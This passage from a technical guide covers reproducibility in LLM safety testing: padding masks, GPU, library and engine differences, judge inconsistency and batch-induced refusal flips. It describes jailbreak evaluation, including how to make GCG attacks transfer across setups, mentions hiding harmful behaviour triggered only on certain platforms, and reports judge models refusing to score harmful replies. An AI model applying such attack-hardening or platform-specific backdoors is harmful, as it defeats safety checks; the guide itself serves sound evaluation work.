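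A wrong mask affects the output more, because the model then treats the padding as text. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately left padding unmasked in tests of ten models. With eight padding tokens before "Are you a human?", Llama-2-7B returned an empty reply, and with 16 it produced gibberish. Large amounts of padding also changed refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. Hugging Face recommends passing the mask to `generate()` whenever possible, because the function otherwise has to infer it.

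The position numbers also have to account for padding. A model uses them to tell where each token stands, and the first real token should have position 0. `generate()` derives the positions from the mask by counting the ones up to each token and subtracting 1:

| | Padding | Padding | Padding | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
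| Position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The subtraction would give the padding a position of −1, so the code raises it to 0. A script that calls the model directly should calculate positions the same way. If it numbers the whole row from 0, the first real token gets position 3. Models such as GPT-2, which learn a separate vector for each position, then use the wrong vectors. Llama's method depends on the distances between tokens, so the same shift should affect only the rounding in its calculations.

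*AdversariaLLM*'s comparison of batched and single-prompt replies, described earlier, also includes a count of complete matches. For Llama 3.1 8B, the toolbox's own batching code reproduced the 256-token reply to the same prompt run alone 71% of the time, while the standard `generate()` did so 19% of the time. The full table of matching tokens covers six models:

| Model | `generate()` | AdversariaLLM's code | Ratio |
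|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 23.05 | 40.95 | 1.78 |
| zephyr_7b_r2d2 | 0.45 | 109.95 | 244.33 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.50 | 45.55 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.70 | 30.15 | 1.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.30 | 52.15 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.50 | 52.85 | 7.05 |
| Average, as published | 22.10 | 55.60 | 2.12 |

Phi-3-mini was the only one of the six to get worse. The published average improvement of 2.12 doesn't match the ratio of the two averages beside it, 55.60 / 22.10, which is about 2.52. One model, zephyr_7b_r2d2, also dominates the result. Without it, the averages are 26.4 and 44.3, a ratio of 1.7.

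The Llama 3.1 figures also conflict. If 19% of replies matched for all 256 tokens, the average match would be at least 49 tokens, but the average in the table is 7.5. If 71% matched in full, the average would be at least 182, but the table has 52.85. The percentages and the table must therefore come from different measurements, and neither is a reliable measure of the effect's size.

The zephyr result still supports the team's claim that something besides rounding was wrong. An average of 0.45 means that at least 55% of the replies differed at the first token. Near-ties are unlikely to be that common at the start of a reply, and the same model matched for 110 tokens with the other code. An error in the mask, the positions or the special tokens seems more likely.

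For Llama 3.1, we can make a rough comparison with the rates that Chu and colleagues measured. If 0.32 to 0.51% of tokens changed independently, replies would match for the first 140 to 175 or so of the 256 tokens, on average. Both figures in the table are far lower, but the prompts were different, and the first tokens of a reply may be less certain than later ones.

### Distinguishing rounding from a padding fault

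Comparing logits distinguishes the two causes better than comparing text does. atbolsh added different amounts of left padding to a prompt with an image and compared Gemma 4's logits with those for the unpadded prompt. At 12 of the 13 padding lengths, the largest change was between 0.4 and 0.7, which is ordinary BF16 rounding for this model, but with seven padding tokens it was 40.

The fault appeared when the total length was one more than a multiple of 32, and only for prompts with images. Google staff reproduced it. The greedy reply looked like a plausible but short image caption, so someone reading only the text could have mistaken the fault for normal variation.

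The following code makes the same comparison for text prompts. It uses the model and tokenizer from the earlier scripts, with padding on the left. The first prompt should be shorter than at least one of the others so that it is padded in the batch.

```python
import torch

def first_logits(texts):
    batch = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
        [[{"role": "user", "content": t}] for t in texts],
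        add_generation_prompt=True, tokenize=True, return_dict=True,
        padding=True, return_tensors="pt",
    ).to(model.device)
    positions = (batch["attention_mask"].cumsum(-1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
    with torch.inference_mode():
        out = model(**batch, position_ids=positions)
    return out.logits[0, -1].float()     # first prompt, next token

alone = first_logits(prompts[:1])
again = first_logits(prompts[:1])
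batched = first_logits(prompts[:8])
top = alone.topk(2).values

print("change on repeating:", (again - alone).abs().max().item())
print("change in a batch:", (batched - alone).abs().max().item())
print("lead of the top token:", (top[0] - top[1]).item())
```

The first number should be exactly 0. If it isn't, the software or hardware is giving different results for identical input, and batch comparisons mean little until the tester finds the cause. The second number measures the combined effect of batching and padding. A value in the tens points to a fault, though the normal range depends on the model and the precision.

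You can use the third number to tell whether the change could alter the token. In the worst case, the top logit falls by the largest change and the second-highest rises by the same amount, so their order can reverse only if the lead is at most twice the largest change. If the largest change is 0.5, a lead above 1 means that this token cannot change in this batch.

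## Changing the GPU, the library version or the inference engine

A tester who repeats an old test often has a different GPU, a newer version of Transformers or a faster inference engine. Each of these can change the replies, even if the weights, prompts and decoding settings stay the same. It is best to change them one at a time, because otherwise it is hard to tell which one caused a difference.

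### A different GPU model

A GPU's software library contains many matrix multiplication kernels and chooses one according to the GPU model and the shape of the matrices. Two GPU models can therefore add the same products in different orders. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes.

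Tensor cores, the GPUs' matrix units, also round intermediate sums differently from one generation to the next, and NVIDIA doesn't document how. A kernel can therefore give different bits on another GPU even if it adds in the same order.

Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding in BF16, using three GPUs one at a time. Depending on the model and benchmark, the generated text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31 to 100% of problems. Repeated runs on the same GPU differed in at most 25% of comparisons, and the team attributes these differences to changes in the batches.

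The team also measured how far a change of GPU moves the top token's lead over the second. The median shift was 0.063 in BF16. Near zero, the share of tokens with a lead below x was about 0.06x to 0.17x, depending on the model. Only half of the shifts go against the leading token, so the chance that a token changes is roughly

½ × 0.06 × 0.063 = 0.19% to ½ × 0.17 × 0.063 = 0.54%

If each token changes independently, a 50-token refusal would differ on another GPU 9 to 24% of the time, and a 512-token reply would differ 62 to 94% of the time. These figures are rough because they treat every shift as equal to the median. The team's own fuller calculation typically overestimated the measured divergence by a factor of 1.5.

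Llama 3.2's chat template includes the current date, so a change of date between runs can be mistaken for a hardware effect. When the team's runs extended past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts diverged between GPUs in a comparison that otherwise had no divergence. The team fixed the date for its reported results.

### A different number of GPUs

An engine can split each matrix multiplication across several GPUs, which is called tensor parallelism. For a sum of 4,096 products, two GPUs might add 2,048 each and then combine their totals, while four GPUs would add 1,024 each. This difference in grouping can change the rounding. Transformers' `device_map="auto"` instead places whole layers on each GPU, so using more GPUs of the same kind shouldn't, by itself, regroup the sums.

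Yuan and colleagues compared 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU models (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran them in vLLM, an engine built to serve many requests quickly. According to the paper's summary, accuracy varied by up to 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens under BF16 and greedy decoding.

Both figures are standard deviations, and both come from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so 9% is about 2.7 answers. On the A100s alone, the model solved:

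| Format | 2 GPUs, batch 8 | 2 GPUs, batch 16 | 2 GPUs, batch 32 | 4 GPUs, batch 8 | 4 GPUs, batch 16 | 4 GPUs, batch 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| FP32 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The lowest and highest BF16 scores differ by five answers, or 16.7 points. There are too few problems to tell which setting matters most. The standard deviation was larger on the L40S than on the A100, even though the token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100.

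The 9,000-token figure comes from long chains of reasoning, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens, are a better guide to a typical refusal test. In BF16, its text diverged on 77.6% of 500 mathematics problems, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.94 percentage points, or about five answers.

In FP32, Llama's text still diverged on 9.2% of the problems. For the reasoning model, the paper gives two FP32 figures for the same benchmark, 2.2% in its main text (quoted in the previous section) and 5.8% in its appendix. Both are far below the BF16 figure.

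### A newer version of Transformers

A library upgrade can change which tokens the model attends to, as well as rounding. In sliding-window attention, for example, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. With a window of 4,096, the last token of a 9,000-token prompt should attend to tokens 4,905 to 9,000.

According to the release notes in *pypi transformers 4.56.0*, the library had been passing FlashAttention a window size that was off by one. In the example, the last token would have attended to one token too many or too few. The error affected prompts that were already longer than the window.

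Version 5.1 made a larger correction. DepScope, a site that tracks changes in software packages, lists a fix for models such as Afmoe, whose cache ignored the window during generation. Before the fix, the last token in the example could have attended to all 9,000 tokens. Now it doesn't attend directly to the first 4,904. The change could matter for attacks that place a harmful request before a long stretch of harmless text.

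The table lists these and other changes to masks, caches and attention code from version 4.56 onwards.

| Version | Change | Results it could alter |
|---|---|---|
| 4.56 | Corrects the window size for FlashAttention | Replies to prompts longer than the window |
| 4.56 | Ignores a checkpoint's request for a fixed-size "hybrid" cache and uses one that grows with the text | Replies from models with that setting, through rounding |
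| 4.56 | Corrects the mask for chunked attention, which works within fixed blocks of text, when a prompt has left padding | Replies to padded prompts in a batch |
| 4.56 | Replaces Qwen2's RMSNorm code with PyTorch's | Replies from models that use this code, through rounding |
| 5.1 | Enforces the sliding window in models whose cache ignored it | Replies that involve more text than the window holds |
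| 5.1 | Applies the chosen attention code to every part of T5Gemma2 | Replies from that model |
| 5.2 | Moves all models to a new interface for attention masks | Mainly tests with custom attention code |
| 5.2 | Stops using FlashAttention by default in ModernBERT | Labels from a judge built on ModernBERT |

Version 5.0 also changed the default precision, as described earlier, and that change can affect any script that sets no `dtype`.

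Cyrilvallez (2025) had earlier reported, in *Fix mask slicing for models with HybridCache*, that these models used the wrong part of the mask whenever the text was longer than the sliding window. The silent loss of a mask in custom attention code, described earlier, happened to a contributor whose documentation fix appears on SemanticDiff. The contributor lost the causal mask, which hides later tokens, after changing a minor detail.

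The "breaking" label in the release notes doesn't reliably identify changes that alter replies. The notes for version 4.56 list the chunked-attention and RMSNorm changes among the ordinary fixes, but one breaking change that Releasebot lists for a recent 5.x release moves the code for distributing a model's experts across GPUs into its own file.

### An upgrade test

A tester can check an upgrade by running the same prompts in the old and new versions and comparing the input token IDs first. If the IDs match, the tester can then compare the logits up to the first reply token that differs.

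Twenty to fifty prompts are enough to find most faults if they cover the cases in the table. At least one prompt should be longer than the model's sliding window. The tester should keep the GPU and PyTorch version the same. Transformers 4.56 requires PyTorch 2.2 or later and version 5.1 requires 2.4 or later, so upgrading Transformers can force a PyTorch upgrade. In that case, the tester should install the newer PyTorch in both environments first.

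This script uses the model, tokenizer and greedy settings from the earlier scripts. The tester runs it with the argument `save` in the old environment and `compare` in the new one.

```python
import sys, torch

model.generation_config = greedy

def run(prompt):
    batch = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
        [{"role": "user", "content": prompt}],
        add_generation_prompt=True, date_string="26 Jul 2024",
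        tokenize=True, return_dict=True, return_tensors="pt",
    ).to(model.device)
    out = model.generate(**batch, max_new_tokens=64, output_logits=True,
                         return_dict_in_generate=True)
    n = batch["input_ids"].shape[1]
    return {"ids": batch["input_ids"][0].tolist(),
            "reply": out.sequences[0, n:].tolist(),
            "logits": torch.cat(out.logits).float().cpu()}  # a row per token

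results = [run(p) for p in prompts]

if sys.argv[1] == "save":
    torch.save(results, "old.pt")
else:
    for k, (old, new) in enumerate(zip(torch.load("old.pt"), results)):
        if old["ids"] != new["ids"]:
            print(k, "the input token IDs differ")
            continue
        same = 0
        for a, b in zip(old["reply"], new["reply"]):
            if a != b:
                break
            same += 1
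        # The first differing token still follows identical text.
        steps = min(same + 1, len(old["logits"]), len(new["logits"]))
        change = (new["logits"][:steps] - old["logits"][:steps]).abs().amax(1)
        print(k, "matching tokens:", same,
              "first change:", change[0].item(),
              "largest change:", change.max().item())
```

The pattern of differences points to the cause:

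| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The input IDs differ | Chat template or tokenizer |
| Every logit change is exactly 0 | The upgrade did not affect these prompts |
| Small changes in most prompts | Rounding |
| Large changes only in prompts longer than the window | Sliding-window mask or cache |
| The first logits match, but later ones change a lot | Cache |

Whether a change counts as small depends on the model. The tester can see how large ordinary rounding differences are by running the script in the old environment with `eager` attention, then with `sdpa`, and comparing the results.

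If the result is still unclear, the tester can repeat the comparison in FP32. Rounding differences should almost disappear, while a wrong mask should still cause a large change. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, calculating in FP32 reduced the median shift between the A100 and the L40S from 0.063 to 0.000018.

The script runs one prompt at a time, so it can't detect padding faults. The batch comparison from the previous section can detect them if the tester runs it in both versions.

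### A different inference engine

Testers switch engines mainly for speed. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Qwen3 30B generated about 12 tokens per second with Transformers and 137 with SGLang, an engine for serving many users.

The study compared Transformers with the engines vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy, llama.cpp and Ollama. It ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using greedy decoding in FP16 and one prompt at a time. It applied the chat template outside the engines so that each would receive the same text. The largest spread in accuracy between engines was 16.6 percentage points, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models on GSM8K, in percent.

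| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, L40 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, H100 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, L40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 84.23 | 83.93 | 78.47 | 78.01 |
| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 84.00 | 78.24 | 78.24 |
| vLLM | 83.85 | 84.08 | 78.32 | 78.54 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 83.62 | 78.24 | 78.92 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 84.76 | 73.54 | 73.31 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 73.31 | 61.87 | 61.71 |

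Moving Transformers from the H100 to the L40 changed the scores by 0.30 and 0.46 points, a net change of four and six answers. No engine's score changed by more than a point, though more individual answers may have changed and cancelled each other out.

Default settings explain most of the large gaps between engines. Ollama added a second start-of-text marker to prompts that already had one, even in its raw mode, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. The study corrected these defaults one at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K again:

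| Correction | Engine and model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra marker | Ollama, Llama | 74.30 | 82.64 | +8.34 |
| Remove the extra marker | Ollama, DeepSeek | 61.87 | 69.22 | +7.35 |
| Remove the extra marker | LMDeploy, DeepSeek | 73.54 | 78.24 | +4.70 |
| Set the penalty to 1.0 | Ollama, Llama | 74.30 | 75.97 | +1.67 |
| Set the penalty to 1.0 | Ollama, DeepSeek | 61.87 | 73.54 | +11.67 |

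Without the extra marker, DeepSeek scores the same in LMDeploy as in SGLang and llama.cpp. The two corrections for DeepSeek in Ollama add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so their effects probably overlap. A repetition penalty is especially harmful in mathematics, where a correct solution has to repeat numbers from the question.

The study attributes the 16.6-point spread to the engine, with the decoding parameters held constant. But Ollama's penalty is a decoding parameter, and the extra marker changes the prompt. The spread is therefore a good estimate of how much scores can change when someone switches engines without checking the defaults, but it greatly overstates the effect of numerical differences. These defaults don't affect every model. Qwen3 4B has no start marker in its template, and its score in Ollama was within 0.1 points of its score in Transformers.

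### Numerical differences between engines

The study also switched off individual optimizations. None of these changes moved a GSM8K score by more than about one point. The effects were larger on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions where each answer is worth 0.51 points.

Prefix caching had one of the largest effects. The engine stores its results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. Like the cache of keys and values described earlier, this can change the order of addition. Switching prefix caching off in Ollama raised DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.54 points, or seven answers, but switching it off in llama.cpp lowered the score by 0.51 points. Prompts in a safety test often begin with the same system text, so prefix caching could affect nearly all of them. The order of the prompts may also matter, because the first one has no stored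 results to reuse.

CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay it, changed GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points. Engines can also break exact ties between tokens differently. PyTorch picks the token with the lowest ID, while LMDeploy's choice depends on which parallel process finishes first. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.54 points and barely changed its GSM8K score.

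No optimization consistently raised or lowered the scores, so a tester can't correct for an engine by adding a fixed amount. The study also compared the engines layer by layer and found that small differences built up across the layers until the top token changed, with no single layer responsible.

These differences matter most when two models have similar scores. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B led DeepSeek by 35.86% to 33.33% in Transformers, but DeepSeek led by 35.86% to 35.35%, a difference of one question, in LMDeploy. Sampling doesn't remove the gaps between engines. At temperature 0.7, the spread on GSM8K was almost the same as with greedy decoding.

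Someone can also use numerical differences between platforms to hide harmful behaviour in a model, so that it appears only on certain platforms. *The Silent Hyperparameter* cites security studies that have done this.

### Attacks built in Transformers and scored in vLLM

GCG needs gradients, so researchers usually run its search in Transformers. They may then generate the replies in vLLM because it is faster. In that case, the attack success rate (ASR) measures how well the attack carries over to vLLM, and it may be lower than in Transformers.

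One reason is that the search is tuned to the numerical results of one setup. Suppose it stops as soon as the model's reply begins with "Sure", when that token's lead over "I" is only 0.05. The median shift between GPUs in BF16 was 0.063, and a change of engine may cause a shift of similar size. "I" could then overtake "Sure" in vLLM, and the model would refuse. Continuing the search until the lead is larger should produce attacks that work more often on other setups.

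*The Silent Hyperparameter* found that one model's ASR on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts varied by engine, but it didn't test attacks built in one engine and scored in another. Its benchmark results give some idea of how much scores can differ between engines. On GSM8K, vLLM and Transformers were within 0.4 points of each other for all five models. On GPQA, Qwen3 30B scored 45.45% in Transformers and 40.15% in vLLM. Some of that gap is run-to-run variation, because vLLM's score for this model had a standard deviation of 1.44 points across seeds.

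To keep the input the same, the tester can give vLLM the token IDs from the search instead of text. This avoids adding a second start marker and preserves token sequences that no text can produce. The script should also set the precision, repetition penalty and stop tokens explicitly.

Running the original requests without the attack in both engines also helps. If the compliance rate on these requests differs between engines, the cause is probably a setting that affects every prompt. If only the results for the attacked prompts differ, the tester can generate those replies again in Transformers. An attack that works there but fails in vLLM probably depends on a token whose logit is only slightly higher than the next highest. The tester can check this by comparing the logits at the first token where the two replies differ.

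## Scoring responses, and how often a numerical difference changes the verdict

A changed word in a reply affects the result of a safety test only if the judge then gives the reply a different label. The judge is often a language model too, with its own prompt, precision and decoding settings, so its label can change even when the reply stays the same. When a label differs between two runs, the tester first has to rule out the judge as the cause.

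### How a local judge can flip

Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta, reads the request and the reply inside a fixed prompt and writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. The verdict depends mainly on the logits of those two words. In BF16, logits between 16 and 32 move in steps of 0.125. If "unsafe" leads by one step and all other tokens are very unlikely, its probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.125)) = 53.1%

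If a different batch lowers "unsafe" by one step and raises "safe" by one, "unsafe" now trails by 0.125 and its probability falls to 46.9%. At a threshold of 50%, the label changes from harmful to harmless, although the reply is the same. A threshold of 60% would give "harmless" both times. Raising the threshold can therefore lower the attack success rate (ASR) without any change in the model under test.

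Template faults can affect the judge's prompt too. *JailbreakBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, includes a Llama Guard prompt that already contains the instruction markers. If a script also applies the chat template, it adds a second set. The instruction to give a verdict comes last, after the reply, so truncating a long input at the end would remove it. Decoding the judge's input token IDs reveals both faults.

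To freeze a local judge, the tester needs to fix the commit hash of its weights and tokenizer, the exact text of its prompt, the precision, the batch size, the length limit and the threshold.

### How often hosted judges disagree with themselves

A harness may leave the judge's decoding settings to the provider. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool set neither a temperature nor a seed for its judge, so the judge ran at the provider's default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the border between pass and fail disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

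Setting the temperature to 0 helped but didn't solve the problem. In 690 calls to two providers, the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items, even when the judge could choose only the most likely token. Tamba tested items near the border, so these figures apply to difficult replies and don't measure how often verdicts change in a whole test. Anthropic has also deprecated the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so testers who use those models as judges can't set it to 0.

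*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a larger sample, from attacks on two open-weight models protected by seven safeguards. A judge scored each reply against a rubric, and a threshold turned the score into a label. Alotaibi and Ahmed fixed the judge's version, set its temperature to 0 and compared 6,474 pairs of calls with identical prompts. The score differed in 17.6% of pairs and the label in 4.7%, so about a quarter of the score changes crossed the threshold.

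The rate also depends on the replies. In the check from *The Instability of Safety* described earlier, the same judge was much less consistent on one model's replies than on another's. Repeated runs can also differ on tasks other than judging. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* ran five hosted models on eight tasks, ten times each, with settings meant to make them deterministic, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15%. Because that figure measures task performance, it can't be used as a judge's error rate.

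### Measuring and reducing the judge's disagreement

The tester can measure the judge's self-disagreement by sending it the same stored replies twice. A local judge normally returns identical labels when the batches are the same, which would hide any sensitivity to batching, so the following code changes the batch size and the order of the replies for the second pass. `judge` stands for the tester's own function, which returns a list of labels.

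```python
import hashlib, json

JUDGE = {"model": "organization/judge-name", "commit": "full-commit-hash",
         "prompt": "hash-of-the-judge-prompt",
         "dtype": "bfloat16", "threshold": 0.5}

def key(request, reply):
    text = json.dumps([JUDGE, request, reply], sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

pairs = sorted(set(zip(requests, replies)))        # each text once
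first = judge(pairs, batch_size=1)
second = judge(pairs[::-1], batch_size=16)[::-1]   # different batches

changed = [p for p, a, b in zip(pairs, first, second) if a != b]
print("self-disagreement:", len(changed) / len(pairs))

verdicts = {key(*p): label for p, label in zip(pairs, first)}
```

With a hosted judge, the provider controls the batches, so the second pass should run at another time of day.

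The last line stores each verdict under a hash of the text and the judge's settings. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a similar cache. If two runs produce the same reply, both get the same label, so the judge can't cause a flip between them. The cache also preserves wrong labels, so it makes the judge's labels repeatable but not more accurate.

A majority of several votes gives a more stable stored label than a single vote. Suppose a judge labels a reply harmful 90% of the time. Two single votes disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, but two majorities of five votes disagree only 1.7% of the time. If the judge labels the reply harmful 50% of the time, more votes don't help, because two majorities still disagree half the time.

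Alotaibi and Ahmed labeled each distinct reply by a majority of five votes. To test how much noise remained, they graded one full set of replies twice and compared the labels. Between 1 and 8% of labels still changed, depending on the safeguard, which suggests that many of the unstable replies were about equally likely to get either label on a single vote. Testers can find these replies if they keep all the votes.

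A judge may also return no verdict, since a model trained to refuse harmful requests can refuse to score harmful replies. In the same study, this happened with 240 of 8,003 replies. The abstentions were concentrated among successful attacks, so counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the ASR by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. A second judge from another developer labeled all 240 and found 167 harmful. A harness should therefore record "no verdict" as a third label.

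To measure how often the judge agrees with a person, one of the two researchers labeled 618 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Most were hard cases on which the judge had split its votes or abstained, and 80 were a random sample of replies with unanimous votes. The researcher agreed with the judge on 56% of the split cases, which is about chance, and on 79% of the unanimous sample. Over the whole set, the researcher labeled 494 replies harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. When the researcher labeled the same replies again later, 93% of the labels were unchanged, so human verdicts also vary.

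A tester can check for changes in a hosted judge by sending it the same set of texts before each run. *JailbreakBench* includes a suitable public set of 200 jailbreak prompts, each labeled by three human experts, and 100 harmless examples. If a judge normally changes 4.7% of its labels between passes, about 14 of the 300 should change. More than about 21 changes would be unusual enough to suggest that the provider has altered something.

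### JudgeZoo's 13 judges

Researchers often write their own judge prompts or choose their own thresholds, which makes their ASRs hard to compare. JudgeZoo, a companion package to *AdversariaLLM*, provides 13 judges from earlier work through one interface. Testers can use it without the rest of the toolbox.

| Type | Judges |
|---|---|
| General model with a judging prompt (4) | Adaptive Attacks/PAIR, AdvPrefix, StrongREJECT rubric, XSTest |
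| Model fine-tuned for judging (8) | AegisGuard, HarmBench, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, MD-Judge v0.1, MD-Judge v0.2, StrongREJECT |
| Filter for false positives (1) | Best-of-N |

"StrongREJECT" can refer to either a rubric for a general model or a fine-tuned model, so a paper that reports "StrongREJECT scores" should specify which it used. Some judges return a probability of harm, while others return a rating or a category. Calculating an attack success rate (ASR) from probabilities or ratings requires a threshold.

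A prompt-based judge can run on a local model or on a hosted one from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. JudgeZoo warns testers when their setup differs from the published one, for example because it uses a different general model. If a paper's scores come from a hosted model and a tester applies the same rubric with a local 8-billion-parameter model, the two sets of scores are not comparable.

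The run continues after a warning, so the tester should save the log with the results. A settings check also can't detect when a provider has changed a hosted model without renaming it, but rerunning the judge on stored texts can.

### Kadadekar's four studies of batching and refusals

In 2024, *JailbreakBench* already described GPU randomness as "usually negligible" for local models, the phrase quoted in the first section. It also compared local models with copies hosted on Together AI and found that the ASR differed by at most 1 to 3%. This supports a claim about the overall rate but doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed.

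In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) counted individual verdicts in four studies. In the main comparisons, the same models received the same prompts in different batches, using greedy decoding and FP16, mostly in vLLM. A flip was a change in a prompt's label between two batch conditions.

The first study covered three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 31,410 scored replies. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for bias. Capability questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as a comparison. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. When Kadadekar repeated the test on prompts chosen for their instability, the rates were 1.68% for safety and 0.42% for capability.

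Most of the apparent flips came from the scoring. Kadadekar had used automatic rules, and a reviewer who read 63 of the changed cases judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were refusals in different words. For example, a rule that searches for "I can't" matches "I can't help with that" but may miss "I won't help with that". Such a rule would pass a test of self-disagreement, because it always gives the same label to the same text, but it can count a harmless change of wording as a flip.

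After this correction, Kadadekar estimates that about 0.16% of labels changed. Scaling the original 0.51% by 17/63 gives a similar figure, 0.14%. The corrected rate is also close to the uncorrected rate for capability questions, so the first study provides only weak evidence that batching affects safety answers more than others. The corrected rate depends on a single reviewer, and nobody measured how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

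In the second study, which covered 15 models and 127,224 records, safety labels flipped slightly less often than capability labels overall (0.94 times as often). The safety flip rate ranged from 0 to 2.39% depending on the model, and the type of safety training didn't predict it. This study also used automatic rules for scoring, so its rates probably include many cases where only the wording changed.

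The best predictor of flips was how often a model's text changed between batches (a correlation of 0.91). Part of this relationship is automatic, because under a fixed rule a label can't change unless the text does. A tester can still use it by running the prompts alone and in a batch, comparing the texts without a judge, and looking more closely at models whose replies change often.

The direction of the flips differed between studies. Among the 15 models, 159 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so batching made the models look slightly safer. In the third study, which varied the other prompts in a batch of eight, 28 of 31 flips were towards unsafe replies. The direction therefore seems to depend on the models and prompts, so a tester can't correct for batching by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

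The third study found no overall effect of the other prompts, but it could detect only differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar could confirm for only 22.1% of cases that the prompts had run together. The paper describes this study's scorer once as a language model judge and once as automatic rules, which makes the 31 flips harder to interpret.

The fourth study tested the cause. Kadadekar took 55 cases that had flipped in the first study and ran them again in vLLM on an H100 GPU:

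| Kernels | Cases | Changed texts | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

With standard kernels, 22 of the 55 flips recurred, but none did with batch-invariant kernels. This is strong evidence that the batch-dependent order of addition caused the flips on this setup. That 22 in 55 isn't a rate for ordinary prompts, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped.

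The first and fourth studies used only small models, and all the main comparisons used FP16. BF16 rounds more coarsely, so a BF16 test of the same models might produce more flips than Kadadekar found.

### Replaying greedy replies to stored attacks

After their attack searches had finished, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 of the resulting prompts to the protected models again, 100 for each safeguard, and compared the new replies with those recorded during the attack. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical and decoding was greedy, but 6.3% of the replies differed. The median pair of differing replies matched for the first 448 characters and then continued with different but coherent text.

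The team attributes the differences to near-ties between tokens and to the different batches in the replay. This explanation fits what other studies found, but the team didn't confirm it by rerunning the prompts with batch-invariant kernels.

The text changed in 6.3% of responses. With a verdict cache, only a changed text can get a new label, so numerical differences could have flipped at most 6.3% of verdicts. The actual share was probably far lower, since a refusal usually remains a refusal when its wording changes. Without a cache, the judge would also have flipped some verdicts on unchanged texts, since it disagreed with itself 4.7% of the time, almost as often as the texts changed.

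### An 8.9-point spread between engines

Changing the inference engine can shift the ASR much more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* ran JailbreakBench prompts in Transformers and five other engines. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the highest and lowest ASRs were 8.9 percentage points apart. Llama 3.1 8B had a low ASR in every engine. In vLLM, for example, its ASR was 2.0%, compared with 51.8% for DeepSeek.

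The extra start-of-text marker and the repetition penalty described in the previous section may explain part of the DeepSeek spread. The study corrected these defaults only on GSM8K and GPQA, so their effect on the ASR is unknown.

Removing LMDeploy's extra marker brings all the engines except Ollama within 0.23 points of each other on GSM8K, but leaves a gap of 4.55 points, or nine answers, on GPQA. Defaults could therefore account for most of the spread in ASR or for only some of it.

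On GPQA, DeepSeek's outputs were also over 9,000 tokens shorter on average in Ollama than in Transformers. If something similar happened with the jailbreak prompts, the judge would have scored very different replies.

Chance could also contribute. A reasoning model writes a long text before it answers, so a small numerical difference can lead the engines to generate different text. Suppose that each engine in effect draws a new reply to each of 100 prompts, and that each prompt has either a 10% or a 90% chance of getting a compliant one. The number of compliant replies then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Even if no engine made the model less safe, the highest and lowest ASRs among six engines would differ by about 7.6 points on average, which is only slightly less than the 8.9-point spread.

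Llama's stability fits both explanations. A model that refuses nearly every prompt by a wide margin has few verdicts that a small difference can change. Even Ollama's extra marker, which lowered Llama's GSM8K score, did not make the model comply noticeably more often with jailbreaks.

Rerunning the test with identical token IDs and no repetition penalty would show how much of the spread comes from defaults. If the remaining verdict changes between two engines go about equally in both directions, numerical differences are the likely cause. If nearly all go in one direction, some setting probably still differs.

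### Texts, verdicts and rates

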